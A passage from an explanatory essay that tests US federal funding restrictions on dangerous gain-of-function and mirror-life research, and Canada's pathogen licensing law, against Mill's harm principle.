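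A government can act on this warning without settling the non-identity problem. People born a century after mirror bacteria had ruined the world's crops might owe their existence to the disaster and, if so, could not say it had made them worse off. But the fisherman and his children are alive now, and the bacteria could kill them. Because the damage might be permanent, the government has a reason to act before anyone has proved the danger. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so a government that planned to respond to early accidents could be too late.

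In the two-period example, one government controls the decision. With mirror life, waiting keeps the choice open only if every country waits. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, and to promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects that someone else is trying to. A country that built a mirror bacterium first in order to study defences against it could cause the disaster it wanted to prevent.

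## How do actual rules for dangerous research justify their limits?

In July 2026 the US government decided to stop funding attempts to create mirror organisms, along with a wide range of experiments on ordinary viruses and bacteria, but it did not make this research illegal. American rules on dangerous biological experiments have mostly been conditions on federal grants, so a laboratory that uses only private money can often ignore them. Restricting only federal funding would be reasonable if taxpayers simply preferred to spend their money on something else. It is harder to defend if the research could kill millions of people, because bystanders are in the same danger whoever pays for it.

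### Grant rules from 2012 to 2025

In 2012, while scientists were arguing about the H5N1 papers, the US government began to review research it funded that used any of 15 dangerous germs and toxins in one of seven kinds of experiment. In October 2014, it also stopped giving new money to experiments likely to make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals.

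The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are germs that could cause a severe pandemic and have been made more harmful or transmissible. Before funding such work, officials had to conclude that its benefits justified its risks and that no safer method would answer the same question equally well. This resembles Feinberg's condition for a criminal ban, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who want the experiment rather than on the government.

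In May 2024 the White House merged and widened these rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the new policy replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and also covered threats to crops and livestock. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy was still narrower than a proposal from the year before. COGR, an association of American research institutions, warned of "substantial new burdens".

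The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and required them to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the NIH announced two days later that it would refuse new applications for such research and suspend existing funding. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (2026), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

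### What the 2026 policy covers

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year. It is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research.

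An experiment falls under the prohibition if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating a mirror organism
2. disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or a vaccine's protection against it
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
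5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The experiment must also be one that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that stops hospitals from working properly or a serious loss of trade in an important farm product. The policy sets no minimum number of deaths.

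If an experiment only might produce one of these outcomes, the government can still fund it after a review. The researcher must declare in writing whether the work could qualify, and an official at the university or company certifies the application. The institution's review committee, with at least five members who know the life sciences, then helps the researcher write a full assessment of risks and benefits. The assessment goes to a single national review body, which normally has 90 days to make a recommendation. The deadline can be 30 days or less in a public health emergency or for work critical to national security.

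The government calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, which is an improvement on letting scientists judge their own work. But the agencies that fund the research set up the body and still make the final decision. Evans and colleagues wanted more separation between funders and the people who control dangerous research. The public also has a smaller role than in Cambridge, where residents made up the whole review board. The policy only encourages institutions to put local people on their committees, and nobody has the job of representing people abroad.

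A researcher who discovers that a federally funded project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of all declarations that a project is safe. After a violation, the researcher or the whole institution can lose current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding. These penalties can apply even to someone who fails to recognise an unexpected danger. A cautious scientist therefore has good reason to declare almost everything potentially dangerous, or to choose another subject.

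The policy also restricts "international research of concern". Federal money may not support any life sciences research in a country of concern, such as China, or by a person or institution of concern in any other foreign country. In other countries with inadequate oversight, officials may fund research that could reasonably threaten public health or security only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work.

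The rule on countries of concern has little to do with how dangerous an experiment is. Read literally, it would stop a grant for counting orchids in China. The earlier executive order was narrower. Apart from gain-of-function work, it covered only research that could reasonably pose a threat. The harm principle could not justify a law against harmless research, so this part of the policy is defensible only as a choice about whom to fund.

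### Designs on a computer

The policy exempts purely computational biology unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist may use federal money to design a new virus on a computer, but the policy applies as soon as a proposal includes plans to make it. The Trump administration warned in 2025 that AI could help malicious people produce harmful pathogens. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration asked a group of officials from several agencies to monitor biology that uses AI, rather than forbidding funding for it.

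The exemption roughly follows Mill's distinction between thought and conduct, since a design that stays on a computer cannot infect anyone. But a design can also work like a published method, because someone else may be able to use it to build the virus.

The company that sells the DNA could stop that person. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of changes in research rules, summarises guidance that the NIH issued in November 2026. By July 2027, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. This requirement is similar to the register that Mill proposed for poisons, but it is another condition of funding, so it does not apply to a buyer without a federal grant.

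### Hazards, risks and benefits

Fouchier's ferret experiments would clearly meet the new definition, because they made a flu virus more transmissible. His very low estimate of the risk would make no difference, even if it were correct. The definition depends on how likely an experiment is to produce a dangerous agent and what that agent could do, not on how likely the agent is to escape.

Better containment therefore cannot make a prohibited experiment eligible for funding. Researchers with a borderline project must write a "risk mitigation plan" that changes the experiment so that it no longer counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. A plan for doing the same experiment more safely does not qualify. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, would have rewarded a laboratory for installing better filters.

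A rule like this mainly limits hazards, the things that could do harm, and takes little account of the probability that they will, although the government describes its approach as "risk-based". Suppose a very secure laboratory wants to make a flu virus more transmissible, with a 1 in a million chance of a leak that would kill 10 million people, so the expected harm is 10 deaths. Suppose also that a careless laboratory grows a natural virus, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people, so the expected harm is 100 deaths. The policy rules out federal money for the flu experiment but not for the careless laboratory, because only the flu experiment enhances a virus.

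Ordinary safety rules have to deal with careless laboratories. In August 2026 the NIH (2026) proposed to extend its safety rules, which now cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, to natural germs that cause disease in people. The extended rules, too, would apply only to institutions the NIH supports.

A ban on hazards that ignores the chance of escape does have an advantage, because it can apply before anyone settles a dispute like the one over Fouchier's laboratory. The ban works much like Stich's assurance principle, except that researchers cannot satisfy it by showing that a leak is very unlikely.

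Officials still have to judge the probability that an experiment will produce a dangerous agent. Work with a "substantial risk" of doing so falls under the prohibition, and work with a "non-trivial likelihood" needs a review. An experiment is exempt if experts think the result "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Like other de minimis thresholds, this exemption ignores the size of the loss. An experiment might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a germ that could kill 100 million people, in a laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing it. If experts judged the creation of the germ "highly unlikely", the experiment would be exempt, although its expected harm is 100 deaths, ten times that of the forbidden flu experiment.

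The older rules relied more on lists of agents, which a scientist can check in a minute without estimating anything. But a list reflects known dangers, so it can easily miss a germ that nobody has made before. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new policy as shifting the focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. This shift had begun earlier, since the 2017 review applied to any germ that met its description and the 2024 policy had broad categories.

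It is less clear how much an experiment's benefits count. According to a footnote, officials should weigh the value of new vaccines and treatments against the possible damage. The ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal agency for health emergencies, similarly describes the forbidden research as having the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". Yet according to the policy's opening, some research is so dangerous that nobody should do it "in any circumstance". Officials may have already judged the benefits of the whole class too small, or they may weigh each experiment separately and exempt promising ones.

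The difference matters for common kinds of work. To find out how bacteria become resistant to a new antibiotic, scientists often grow them with the drug and study the survivors, deliberately producing the third outcome on the list. If officials weigh each experiment, they may decide that learning how to prevent resistance is worth more than the small danger from a few resistant bacteria. If they have already judged the whole class of experiments, the scientists lose their funding. Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

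### Would the limits weaken preparedness?

The government justifies its limits mainly by the danger of the research. The executive order warned that unrestricted gain-of-function research could cause widespread deaths and damage the health system and the economy. In a joint statement on the day of the release, the federal health department (HHS) and the Department of Education also appealed to public spending, saying that "taxpayer dollars are never used" for such research under an "America First" approach to science. Only the argument about danger gives officials a reason to restrict private laboratories too.

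The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) responded the next day. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the policy's definitions are broad, its line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, and its penalties are high. It expects the policy to stop research the country needs to deal with infectious diseases. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safer facilities and better training instead. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on all kinds of infectious disease research.

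The government can reply that its policy does not prohibit the development of vaccines and treatments. But this exemption does little for the basic research that comes before them, because a laboratory may not know until years later that its work will lead to a vaccine.

But ASM has not shown that the loss would be large. In its statement, it does not name an experiment whose benefits the country could not get more safely, and its members include scientists whose grants are at stake. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes a hospital infection specialist, Shahbaz Salehi, who thinks that ending the funding "undermines our primary defense". He also assumes that safer studies could not achieve most of the same results. The government has not published an estimate of the deaths its policy would prevent, either.

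Critics of the pauses have a stronger case about tuberculosis. According to 虎嗅网, they point out that the disease spreads slowly and that doctors can treat it, and that some of the paused projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. If the paused work would have produced a better treatment a year sooner, and that treatment prevented one death in a hundred, the delay would cause more than 10,000 deaths. An escaped strain could kill people, but it would be much less likely than an airborne flu to start a sudden pandemic. For research of this kind, Segal's proposal to spend money on safety seems better than withdrawing support.

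A delay this long is quite possible. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish detailed guidance, and the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the earlier projects on hold until its own requirements were ready. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed them as paused. These researchers were mostly waiting for the government to finish its rules rather than for anyone to learn more about the danger.

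### Is refusing a grant interference?

A scientist who fails to get a grant has suffered no legal penalty or public shaming, and she can look for another funder. Mill separated the question of how far governments should help people from the question of when they may restrain them. On this view, officials could refuse to pay for an experiment because they find it uninteresting, without showing that it endangers anybody.

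This is less convincing when one funder dominates a field. Mill had a similar worry near the end of *On Liberty*. He thought that a country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected legislature, if its universities, railways and banks were all branches of the government and everyone who worked in them depended on it for promotion. An American virologist who loses all federal support for five years may have to give up her career, much as if a court had disqualified her.

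The government also comes closer to coercion when it threatens funds that have nothing to do with the experiment. For example, a university that receives $300 million a year in federal money for the life sciences could lose up to $1.5 billion over five years for concealing a single privately funded experiment. The government is then using the university's dependence on other grants to influence research it doesn't fund, and a threat of that size needs the same justification as a fine.

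Whether the threat counts as coercion depends partly on the baseline used to judge what the university loses, just as harm depended on a baseline in Stich's discussion. The government is only withholding a gift if the university has no claim to next year's grants, but if good proposals normally win money, it is taking away something the university would otherwise have had. The second description is closer to how American universities work, since they hire staff and build laboratories expecting federal grants.

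The policy requires a university with federal life sciences money to look for dangerous gain-of-function research among its privately funded projects and report any it finds to its main federal funder once a year. It strongly encourages the university to stop such research but does not clearly require it to. The executive order goes further by making grant recipients certify that they do not operate or fund certain dangerous research, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether this applies to gain-of-function research everywhere or only in foreign countries. The harm principle can easily support a duty to report, because the burden is light and officials cannot protect people from experiments they don't know about.

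### The private laboratory

A company without federal funding does not even have to report. The policy encourages it to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of getting federal money later, but this gives no incentive to a company that never intends to apply. Other laws still apply to it. The Federal Select Agent Program requires anyone who keeps a listed pathogen or toxin, chosen because it is especially dangerous, to register with the government, whoever funds the work. But this program also relies on a list, and a newly created germ may not be on it.

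To address this gap, the executive order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding, and to draft legislation if they lacked the necessary powers. The new policy, issued more than eight months after that deadline, provided only for a working group to explore the options, and acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute.

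If the government is right that nobody should do this research "in any circumstance", then the funding ban is much too weak. It removes the government's own contribution to the danger, but the same experiment can go ahead in a private lab. Work that moves there may become more dangerous, because officials can no longer inspect it as a condition of a grant.

A law that bound private laboratories would be interference, so it would have to be justified under the harm principle. The danger to other people is, in principle, an adequate reason to restrict an experiment that could start a pandemic. But the present definition is too vague for a criminal law. A scientist who is unsure what "substantial risk" means can ask the agency that funds her and, at worst, lose the grant, but she should not have to guess when the penalty is prison. Congress could avoid much of this problem by requiring a licence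 for a broad class of work and prohibiting only a few experiments that it can describe exactly.

### Canada's licences

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act already covers everyone who works with the germs and toxins it regulates. According to openparliament.ca's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act*, the bill extended a system that had previously dealt only with imports. The Act requires anyone who knowingly works with a human pathogen or toxin to take "all reasonable precautions" to protect the public, and it prohibits controlled activities without a licence unless an exception applies (Justice Canada, 2026). It also binds the government, whereas people harmed by an American federal laboratory cannot rely on strict liability against it.

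Whether a pathogen requires a licence depends on its risk group, which reflects the danger it poses to individuals and the community. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* records 986 licences. There were 916 for Risk Group 2, the lowest group that needs one, 65 for Risk Group 3, only two for Risk Group 4, which contains the most dangerous pathogens, and three for toxins. The agency had also issued 439 security clearances that were still active in March 2019.

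| Who pays for the experiment | United States, dangerous gain-of-function research | Canada, human pathogens in Risk Group 2 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | No funding | Licence, with some exemptions |
| Private donor, at a university with federal life sciences grants | University must identify and report it | Licence, with some exemptions |
| Company with no federal funding | Voluntary oversight, unless another law applies | Licence, with some exemptions |

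The Canadian law fits the harm principle better in one respect, because it restricts people based on the danger they create rather than the source of their funding. It also acts before anyone is hurt. Mill might have objected to the expense for honest scientists, as he did to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale of poison, but a careless laboratory could threaten far more people than a poisoner usually does. More than nine in ten licences are for the lowest risk group that needs one, so the system puts some burden on fairly ordinary work. For most of these laboratories, though, a licence is much less restrictive than a ban.

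A duty to take reasonable precautions, like negligence law, does not address the risk that remains when everyone has been careful. Whether Canada permits an experiment like Fouchier's therefore depends on what its officials are willing to license. The American policy is stricter about that kind of experiment, but only when the government funds it. A country could combine the two by licensing every laboratory that handles dangerous germs and refusing to permit the few experiments whose remaining risk is too great.

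Neither country can protect the fisherman from laboratories elsewhere. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, point out that American controls cannot make other nations adopt similar ones. The virologist Barclay, in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*, wants funders, regulators and researchers worldwide to agree on common limits, and suggests Britain's "cautious yet open approach" as a model. She also thinks tracing how animal viruses might adapt to people helps health authorities prepare, so she would probably allow some work that the United States now refuses to fund. Until governments agree, a strict rule in one country may move an experiment to another with weaker containment, which could put the fisherman in more danger.
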